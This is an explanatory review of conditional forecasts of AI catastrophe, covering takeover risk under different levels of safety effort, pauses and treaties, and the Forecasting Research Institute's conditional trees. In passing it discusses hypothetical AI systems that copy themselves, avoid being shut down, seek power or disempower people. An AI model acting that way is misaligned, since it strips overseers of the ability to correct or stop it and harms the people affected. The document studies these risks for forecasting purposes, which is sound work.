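| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

There were two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials to check their customers and screen for suspicious orders.

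With both safeguards in place, the risk falls by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. This removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability added to the headline forecast, but that forecast already includes some chance that AI would gain such abilities by 2028. The 0.4% applies to both safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the experts expected screening alone to reduce the risk.

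The proportional fall is larger than any in the table from the Delphi study. This could be because the biologists knew which measures to assume, or because they assumed the measures would be adopted. A legal duty to screen orders is already a partial success, whereas "efforts" can fail. The studies also differ in their outcomes and dates, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Most participants had expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had met this condition by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the experts' conditional forecast then had reason to raise the 0.3% estimate towards 1.5%.

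Later evidence pointed slightly the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes Active Site's randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They thought that likelihood would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

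### From strong political will to almost no effort

The biological study covers a danger with fairly well-understood remedies. For AI takeover, the most detailed forecasts by level of political effort come from one person, Ryan Greenblatt. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he described five situations that an AI safety researcher might face and estimated the risk of takeover in each.

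| Plan | Who makes the effort | What it assumes about slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Ten years for safety work, with slow and controlled development |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months, used for safety work |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | No real slowdown, only limited computing power for safety |
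| E | Almost nobody | No slowdown |

A developer that is six months ahead of its closest rival can use some of that lead to work on safety without falling behind. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

That is almost an elevenfold difference, much larger than in the Delphi study. A larger difference makes sense, since Plan E is worse than business as usual and Plan A goes far beyond pragmatic mitigations. But these are one researcher's judgments, and no panel has revised them.

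From Plan E to Plan A, there is more time, but also more money for safety, more cooperation between governments and more concern among the people in charge. The guide *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explicitly assumes, in its own version of Plan C, that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leadership would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. A low risk under that plan would partly reflect how responsible the company is. The gap between 75% and 7% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of a ten-year delay alone.

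Greenblatt concluded that most work should go into improving Plans C and D, even though risk is low under Plan A. Plan A requires exceptional political will, and if that is unlikely to appear, the plan does little to lower overall risk. Improving a more probable situation can reduce overall risk more, even if the risk in that situation remains high.

Christiano made a similar estimate in an online discussion in 2023. He put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if there were no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% overall. If he thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would try, for example, the law of total probability would put his forecast for a world with some effort at about 11%:

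15% = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × r, so r is about 11%

On that assumption, ordinary efforts remove over three-quarters of the danger. This is a larger share than in the Delphi study, but Christiano compared some effort with none, while the Delphi experts compared extra effort with what companies and governments were already doing.

Christiano's 50% also reflects some optimism about the technology. He thought the problem might be easy enough that companies would solve it in order to sell a good product, or because their staff were modestly concerned. He said he had little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and he hadn't found the arguments for it strong enough to treat it as the default outcome. But he put the chance of eventual takeover at 80–90% if the neglect continued indefinitely.

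He was unsure what "no effort" meant, found it hard to separate government regulation from voluntary measures, and doubted that the assumption was fully coherent. In his version, countries pass no new laws against AI, but police and armies still buy AI systems and use them to enforce existing laws and fight wars. Someone could accept both his 50% risk and the 95% given by the person he was debating, because the two figures rest on different conditions. The 95% assumed that whatever people tried would prove insufficient, a condition that some forecasting questions also use. A world where nobody tries and the problem turns out to be easy meets his condition but not that one.

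### Assuming a pause or a treaty

Few forecasts of catastrophe assume a formal agreement between countries. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that was an early attempt to study such policies. The institute, a nonprofit, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing leading AI systems.

The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that varied in how quickly AI advanced and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts then listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the group ranked them by importance. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts identified relevant US policies or agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answered the questions.

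This method divides a large question into smaller ones. To assess policies on AI hardware, for example, the teams forecast how many organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 instead of estimating the risk of extinction. An organisation counted if it had trained a model with computing power within a factor of ten of that used for the first transformative AI. The median chance of more than ten such organisations was 51% with the hardware policies and 68% without them. Fewer developers might make a treaty easier to negotiate and check, but turning the 17-point difference into a change in the risk of catastrophe would require several more forecasts.

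The workshop had about 20 participants, and only five or six answered each question on average. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that more thought or information could easily change them.

One of the scenarios, "Pause Perdures", describes a lasting pause. Terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to an international treaty that bans the largest training runs, and China joins to keep its access to AI chips. By then only four organisations, all American, can build the most advanced models, and China is at least five years behind. Anyone forecasting the risk of catastrophe in this world would be assuming a recent scare, a small number of developers and a very large American lead as well as a pause, and any of these could lower the risk.

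The best-known recent proposal for an agreement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes a much closer race. In this scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wanted to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

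Gan (2026) built a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to examine whether this kind of agreement could last. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a judgment Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The project also judged that the risk would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated the risk from each company's work and governments capped it.

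In the model, danger accumulates month by month, and safety research reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of research at the normal rate multiplies later danger by about 0.36. A simplified version of the calculation for a one-year pause before the full-speed period looks like this:

Without a pause: total danger = 1.39, so the risk is 1 − e^(−1.39) = 75%

After a one-year pause: total danger = 1.39 × 0.36 = 0.50, so the risk is 1 − e^(−0.50) = 39%

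The result is close to 40% because Gan set the rate of safety progress so that a twelve-month pause would produce that figure. The model therefore restates the AI Futures Project's judgment and provides no independent evidence that a pause would nearly halve the risk. Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

The model adds an account of who has to slow down and for how long they can. In its main example, the second country starts six months behind and makes most of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops alone, its rival catches up after 12 months. That would be enough time for Greenblatt's Plan C but hardly enough for Plan B, in which the US government secures up to three years. To get that long, the leader would also have to hold its rival back.

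A slowdown by one country can raise the overall risk. Gan tested a monthly limit on risk that applied only to the leading country while the follower kept racing. The limit lowered the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. It slowed the leader most at the end of the period, when systems were most dangerous, so the follower caught up at a high level of capability. A forecast that assumes the United States slows down could therefore be higher than the headline forecast if the forecaster expects China to continue.

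If both countries stop, the agreement is hard to sustain. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a country that cheats in month 20 can advance faster than one that cheats in month 2, and its rival has less time to respond. Each side therefore has to monitor the other more closely, until the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Matched safety research in both countries extends the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

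The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years. By Gan's figures, a forecaster who assumes a pause that long also assumes much cheaper monitoring, or some other change that keeps both countries in the agreement. A forecaster who assumes only that the two governments sign an agreement should allow for its possible collapse, which might leave the risk no lower than if they had never signed.

Forecasters have separately estimated how likely governments are to act at all. In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to EU enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others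 thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of blocking its release.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as blocking a release, because the models were already out. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than slowing the whole field. The 50% is therefore probably an upper limit on the chance that any of these governments will impose a serious slowdown by 2030, since a government willing to do that would very likely block a release first.

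### Assuming no slowdown to forecast a date

A policy condition can also help forecasters answer a question about timing, a use that Sarma and colleagues recommend. In 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that publishes a newsletter on global risks, estimated the year in which an AI system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They assumed "no government or self-imposed slowdown" and no catastrophe that would interrupt progress.

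The five forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel first reported the middle value as 2039 and later corrected it to 2031. The earliest forecast gave a 10% chance by October 2027, and at least one forecaster thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would never happen.

These dates assume that governments and companies don't slow AI down, so they may be earlier than the forecasters' overall predictions. Someone who expects a slowdown might answer 2031 on this assumption but 2036 overall. The assumption makes the answer depend more on the technology. To learn how much delay the forecasters expect from a slowdown, Sentinel would have to ask them for a second date that assumes one. *AI 2040* contains a pair of dates like this, 2030 and 2040, but the second was chosen as part of a plan.

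Even when Sentinel's forecasters assumed no slowdown, their earliest and latest medians were twenty years apart, so they must disagree about something other than policy. They may expect AI research to progress at different speeds, and they may also have had different systems in mind. Sentinel had told readers that defining superintelligence more precisely wasn't worth the trouble for a periodical, but one forecaster objected that their own median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

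## How do conditional trees choose and combine the conditions?

Most of the conditional questions described so far rest on a guess that dates or policy matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which conditions matter. They asked specialists which future events would most change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and calculated how informative each question would be.

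A conditional tree is a branching diagram of such events. For example, a tree for infection might branch first on whether a person is vaccinated and then on whether they have been near someone ill, and each branch would end in a probability of infection. In the Institute's trees, each branch ends in a probability of extinction from AI. Other diagrams for linking probabilities are more elaborate, but interviewees could learn the basics of this one in about ten minutes.

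### From interviews to 75 questions

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. It found the experts, who were unusually worried, through its funder and its own contacts. Thirteen of them put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, whereas the median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. The team chose superforecasters who put the risk below 10% so that less worried people had some representation.

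Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave an overall probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

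By default, interviewers asked for signs of growing danger, though they sometimes asked for reassuring signs, mainly when someone's estimate was already very high. Most of the resulting questions therefore describe bad news. Interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over more probable ones, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their own technique encouraged this.

The Institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions. One expert, for example, had imagined AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of an important part of public life, so the staff wrote a question about whether "administrative disempowerment" would happen by 2030. The answer would be yes if, among other possibilities, AI systems froze the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year, or kept 5% of adult citizens from voting in a democracy's national election.

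Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five of the Institute's colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf.

This screening was unreliable. For questions about 2030, the stand-ins' ratings were negatively correlated with those that real experts later gave. As a check, the team had randomly kept two of the questions that both groups ranked in the bottom half. One of these, about AI systems that buy goods on their own, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

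The superforecasters' one-minute ratings of the 2030 questions did not predict their considered ratings either. The correlation between the two was 0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. All of them rated a question about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) worthless in the first round, but it later came second among their 2030 questions. The team may well have discarded better questions than some of those it kept.

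The main survey in 2023 had thirteen questions, eleven from the interviews and two popular ones from forecasting platforms. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and the software prompted them to revise answers that broke the rules of probability. Eleven experts took a shorter version with three or six questions chosen at random, so only four to six experts answered each question. In a later survey, the superforecasters answered two more questions from the interviews and eight more from the platforms.

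The two groups started far apart. The superforecasters' average headline probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

### How much is an answer worth?

An event can matter little to a forecast because it would barely change the forecast or because it will almost certainly not happen. The team therefore needed a measure that combined both the size of the change and its likelihood. They used the value of information (VOI). If U is extinction from AI by 2100 and c is the event in question, then

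VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When a person's forecast of a yes-or-no outcome moves from p to q, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as q moves away from p. The VOI is its average over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

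People who are nearly certain about extinction can't score highly on this measure, whatever the question. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise it to one in a thousand. Any higher chance would break the law of total probability. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by its largest possible value for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. This maximum is the entropy of the headline forecast p:

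H(U) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Share of maximum = VOI / H(U)

The result is the fraction of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove, from 0% for an uninformative question to 100% for one whose answer would settle whether extinction happens.

One superforecaster's answers on administrative disempowerment show how the calculation works. This person's headline probability was 0.1%. They gave the event a 0.5% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 10% if it happened. The law of total probability gives the risk r if it doesn't happen:

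0.1% = 0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × r, so r is about 0.05%

The divergence is about 0.367 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't. Therefore:

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198

H(U) = 0.00791

Share of maximum = 0.00198 / 0.00791 = 25%

A quarter of the maximum is a very high score for an event with a 1-in-200 chance. The score is so high because half of this person's total risk (0.05 of the 0.1 percentage points) comes from the unlikely case where the event happens. If 2030 passed without the event, they would halve their estimate.

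The measure depends entirely on a person's own probabilities, so a high score means the person expects to learn a lot, and that expectation could be wrong. The event also doesn't have to cause extinction or even contribute to it, since the interviewers accepted any event that would serve as a sign.

### Which events changed the forecasts most?

The table gives results for six of the interview questions. Relative risk is the probability of extinction if the event happens divided by the headline probability, averaged over the people who answered. The number of people who answered is in brackets.

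| Event | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: share of maximum | Experts: relative risk | Experts: share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 23 | 6.34% (7) | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 13 | 3.55% (8) | 1.9 | 1.26% (5) |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.68% (7) | 1.2 | 0.64% (5) |
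| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.59% (8) | 1.4 | 3.00% (5) |
| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible and cheap by 2030 | 1.9 | 1.37% (8) | 0.8 | 0.18% (5) |
| High AI investment, weak safety indicators and insufficient political attention by 2070 | 1.3 | 0.54% (8) | 4.2 | 10.19% (5) |

The superforecasters' top question combines a disaster with a failure to learn from it. The condition is met if AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and a panel of experts then judges, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. Forecasters with low estimates in the 2022 tournament had argued that people would defend themselves against dangerous AI. After such a failure, a sceptic who relied on that argument would have much less reason for confidence.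 On average, the superforecasters gave the combination a 6% chance.

The experts reacted more strongly to a question about the difficulty of alignment. It covers the few years around the point when the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. The answer is yes only if most of an expert panel strongly agrees that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous. The US Congress must also mention AI safety much less often than it mentioned Covid in 2021. The experts' relative risk of 4.2 applies to the whole combination, so we can't separate the effect of a hard technical problem from that of inattentive politicians. Among experts, only the question about the absence of any aligned AGI by 2070 scored higher, at 14.7% of the maximum.

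As a share of the maximum, this question scored higher among the experts (10.19%) than the superforecasters' top question did among the superforecasters (6.34%). The figures of 23 for the superforecasters and 4.2 for the experts give the opposite order, but they aren't a good measure of which question mattered more to its group, because the room for increase depends on the starting forecast. Someone who starts at 17% can multiply their forecast by six at most before reaching certainty, while someone who starts at 0.1% can multiply it by a thousand.

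McCaslin and colleagues found signs that superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about visible harm, while experts tended to learn most from questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. The samples are too small to rule out chance, and some answers are hard to explain except by chance. For instance, the five experts who considered the pathogen question lowered their forecasts of extinction from AI, on average, when they assumed that cheap extinction-level pathogens were feasible.

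One of the platform questions was whether any government in the United States would limit the computing power available to companies or other users by 2050. Its average score among the superforecasters was 0.13% of the maximum. A forecaster with a headline forecast of 0.25% who gave such limits a 50% chance would reach that score by moving to about 0.28% after one answer and 0.22% after the other.

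Policy changed these forecasts much less than in the Delphi study, where experts cut their estimates by about half when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. But the Delphi experts assumed that the whole world would make a reasonable effort, whereas even a city ordinance would count as a limit on computing power in the Institute's question. The two studies also asked different people, and the worried experts in the Institute's study never saw this question. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a serious international limit.

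The other popular platform questions did little better, and none scored above 0.28%. The team had picked them mainly because they attracted the most forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The questions about whether AI could generate a good full-length film and whether a language model could beat a top chess grandmaster both rounded to 0.00%. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. A gap that large would be unusual if the two sets were equally informative (p = 0.025). For later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.10).

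McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody on the platforms had been trying to write questions that would inform forecasts of extinction. The team had also chosen nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison for their high ratings in the screening, an advantage the platform questions lacked. The result is good evidence that looking for informative questions helps people find them, but it doesn't establish that trees find better ones than another method requiring as much work.

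### How single respondents drive the averages

The superforecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the group's result on administrative disempowerment. The eight people who answered had an average score of 3.55% of the maximum. The superforecaster scored 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. An average of 0.5% would put the question below four others about 2030. The average relative risk depends even more on the superforecaster, who multiplied their forecast by a hundred. The other seven had an average relative risk of about 1. Three of them didn't change their forecasts, and one lowered theirs.

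Averages like these can also form a combination that no one person could consistently believe. A person's relative risk can't exceed one divided by the chance they give the event. The group gave administrative disempowerment an average chance of 16%, which would limit the relative risk to about 6, but the average relative risk was 13. For AI-caused deaths with an ineffective response, the average chance was 6%, which would limit the relative risk to about 17, but the average was 23. One strong opinion raised that average too.

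Some of the extreme answers changed a lot between rounds. The person who gave disempowerment 25% of the maximum in the longer survey had given it 1.8% in the one-minute round. The same person's answer to the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the team had rewritten that question in between. The group average for the question about AI-caused deaths changed less, from 6.82% to 6.34%.

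McCaslin and colleagues defend including the outliers. They argue that one unusual answer in a group of eight may represent a real faction in the wider population, which would be hidden if the answer were dropped. This is reasonable, but a group of eight is too small to show whether the faction is an eighth of all superforecasters or one in a thousand.

As a check, the team also scored each answer against the same person's other answers, which limits the influence of people who gave high numbers to every question. On that measure, the superforecasters' highest-scoring question about 2030 was the one on pathogens. Most of them found it somewhat informative, though nobody gave it more than 5.2% of the maximum. The experts' question about investment, safety and politics fell from second place to around average, so its earlier high score probably came from a minority of the five experts.

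No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. After correction for multiple comparisons, every p-value among the superforecasters was 1. The lowest among the experts was 0.638, for the gap between their highest- and lowest-scoring questions about later dates. The rankings in the table could easily change with another eight superforecasters or another five experts.

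The experts' questions about 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those about 2030 (p = 0.043). This pattern held up better, since removing any single person or question didn't change the conclusion. The experts expected to learn most from events decades away, which is a problem for anyone who wants early warning.

### Sixteen combinations of four events

Separate relative risks are not enough to build a tree. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for deaths, disempowerment, pathogens and power-seeking would make extinction more than 1,300 times as likely as in their headline forecast, a probability well above 100%. Part of the excess comes from the extreme individual answers. The events also overlap. If an AI had killed a million people, its developers would probably have tried to shut it down, so also learning about the shutdown attempt would change the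 forecast little.

The team therefore asked the superforecasters about the combinations directly. Each of the four events either happens or doesn't, which gives 16 scenarios. Seven of the eight superforecasters took part, mostly in February and March 2024. For each scenario, they estimated its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened. The 16 scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet used the law of total probability to show each person the overall probability of extinction their answers implied.

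McCaslin and colleagues then averaged the group's estimates of the chances and extinction risks for each scenario. Averaging probabilities is less sensitive to someone who raises a tiny probability a hundredfold, and it gives more influence to people with high probabilities.

The published two-question version of the tree starts from an overall extinction risk of 0.94%, up from the earlier 0.25%, partly because two people had raised their headline forecasts, one of them to 4.2%. The first question is whether experts will judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and will be cheap to make. The second, which applies to both branches, is whether AI will cause more than a million deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective. If both answers are yes, the risk rises to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the overall figure. If both are no, it falls by about half.

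The superforecasters gave the branch where both happen a 2.82% chance. Multiplying that by 6.21% gives 0.18 percentage points, so this unlikely branch contains almost a fifth of their total risk. Most of the risk is in the other three branches, which include worlds with no such warning.

If all four events happen, the risk is 10.7 times the headline forecast, or about 10%. If none happens, it is 0.3 times the headline forecast, or just under 0.3%. Even after a mass killing by AI, a feeble response, cheap extinction-level pathogens, large-scale disempowerment and an attempt to shut down a power-seeking system, the average sceptical superforecaster would consider extinction less likely than the average worried expert already did in 2023.

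The four events came from the superforecasters' top scores. Disempowerment and AI-caused deaths scored that high largely because of single respondents, so the same few people also influenced the choice of branches. The experts didn't answer the sixteen scenarios, and they have no equivalent tree.

The experts estimated that administrative disempowerment alone would nearly double the risk, from about 17% to 32%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found this surprising, since a serious incident might frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. The Institute replied that very few experts had answered. The experts may also have thought that such an incident would provoke little reaction or be hard to recover from. In an earlier project with many of the same people, the worried group said that escalating incidents with many deaths or heavy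 damage would lower their estimates, mostly because of the reaction they expected.

### Could one question settle the disagreement?

That earlier project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The eight superforecasters in the conditional-tree study had all taken part, so they had spent weeks on the opposing arguments before they rated the questions.

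The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, debating and holding video calls, and the concerned group spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

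Both sides also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. If years went by without one, the concerned group would worry less.

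The Institute used the value of discrimination, a metric related to VOI, to estimate how much a question might reduce disagreement between two people. It compares their current disagreement with the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. One of the top questions was expected to narrow the median pair's 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 5%.

That small figure is not very surprising. If two people agree about the chance of an event, they can't expect its outcome to narrow the gap between their forecasts in percentage points, as long as the lower forecast stays below the higher one. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and they agree that some event has an even chance. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 0.2%. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0%. The gap will be either 29.8 or 10 points, which averages 19.9, the same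 as now. They can expect the gap to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the event is, so that the outcome surprises one of them more than the other.

The small reduction therefore fits the Institute's conclusion that different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't explain much of it either, at least when the deadline is 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a sceptic who gave that 90% chance and an overall risk of 0.12% assumed that such AI would certainly arrive by 2100, the risk could rise to at most 0.13%, by the law of total probability.

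The groups differed far more over what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Such outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will do terrible harm is therefore about how soon the harm will come and whether it will go as far as extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

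For both groups, one of the more informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants could be making sensible use of other people's judgment, but their views could also depend partly on who their peers are. In that case, a group's agreement on a conditional forecast is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

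### The questions in public

Larger groups could show whether the study's results depend on a few unusual people. In August 2024 the Institute published some of its questions as a public series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Forecasters estimate the overall risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and the chances of four events. In four conditional pairs, they also estimate the risk of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't.

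The headline question, posted by lbiii (2024) as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, attracted the most interest. In October 2025 it had 76 forecasters and a combined forecast of 2%, which is eight times the average among the study's superforecasters but far below the experts' 17%.

Fewer people answered the questions about the events. In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* gave a combined chance of 7.9%, half the average of the study's superforecasters. On Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which asks about systems that seek power, 12 people had given a combined chance of 70% by October 2024, higher than the averages of 38% for the study's superforecasters and 54% for its experts.

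In the study, the event that superforecasters found most informative was a million deaths followed by an ineffective response. The public version on Metaculus asks only whether the response will be insufficient if AI kills a million people before 2050. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 34 people was 80%. That forecast can't replace the study's 6%, because it doesn't account for how likely the deaths are.

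A parallel market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, has prices for all four pairs. The implied risk of extinction is 66% after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response and 4% after one with a sufficient response. It is 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it doesn't.

Traders had staked only about 230 units of play money on these answers. The prices imply a risk of 13% if revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can't be above 13%. But they also imply a risk of 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, so the overall risk can't be below 13%. Both pairs of estimates can be right only if the doubling is certain and the shutdown is impossible.

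## How should the condition and the outcome be worded?

The wording of a question can affect the answers more than the condition does. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assume HLMI and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst outcome received an average of 9%. The average answer to their question about extinction or disempowerment, which didn't assume HLMI, was 16.2%. Assuming that HLMI exists should raise the estimated risk, or at least not lower it, but the average was little more than half as high with that assumption. Both medians were 5%, so the gap comes from people with high estimates. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have lowered their estimates, because every point they gave to the worst outcome had to be taken from another.

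### Which AGI, and when?

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that AGI forecasts often treat as one. In the first, a capable system exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. In the second, businesses use it widely. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Common definitions of AGI belong to different stages. "AI that can replace human labour" describes a capability, which is the first stage, while 15% economic growth in a year describes the third. A declaration by experts that AGI has arrived shows only that something has convinced them, not which stage has been reached.

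The stages could be far apart. US manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the delay for AI may be much shorter. But if it were twenty years, TAI by 2070 would require AI that could replace workers by about 2050. Civilisation would also have to survive those twenty years and still be able to achieve record growth. That may be another reason why experts in the tournament's follow-up survey gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance assuming TAI and 6% assuming AGI.

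Letting experts declare when AGI has arrived makes a question easier to settle. The tournament relied on Bostrom's opinion, and LEAP relies on a majority of its panel. However, experts may raise their standards as AI improves, and a catastrophe that struck before they declared AGI would count towards the risk without AGI, where few readers would look for it. Other definitions share this problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems that fall short of AGI could already be dangerous in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

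A capability definition is usually best for a forecast of danger, because a system could do harm before anyone sells it. Respondents may still read adoption into the question. Grace and colleagues told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but suspect that some who answered about occupations considered adoption anyway, which could help explain the 69-year gap between HLMI and the automation of all occupations. They also suggest other explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had also first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last, so earlier questions in a survey may change the answers to later ones.

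The word "by" causes a different problem, because respondents average over every year up to the deadline. The hypothetical forecaster below changes their estimate of when AGI will come, but not of how dangerous it would be in any given period.

| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Chance, as judged in 2022 | Chance, as judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
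| 2050 to 2070 | 4% | 30% | 10% |

Risk given AGI by 2070, in 2022: (10 × 20% + 20 × 10% + 30 × 4%) / 60 = about 9%

Risk given AGI by 2070, in 2026: (40 × 20% + 30 × 10% + 10 × 4%) / 80 = about 14%

A reader who saw the answer rise from 9% to 14% could easily conclude that the forecaster had become more worried about AGI itself. A window of about five years, such as 2031 to 2035, removes most of this averaging. A single year, such as 2033, would remove more, but AGI is so unlikely to arrive in any particular year that most such questions would be void.

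The format of the question also affects how likely forecasters say each window is. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the chance of HLMI by certain years, and the other half for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. A survey that switched formats from one year to the next could halve or double the expected wait even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

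### How long after AGI, and what counts as a catastrophe?

"Extinction by 2100" leaves 70 years of danger after AGI in 2030 but only 31 after AGI in 2069. Suppose that once AGI exists, the chance of extinction is 0.5% a year, whenever it arrived:

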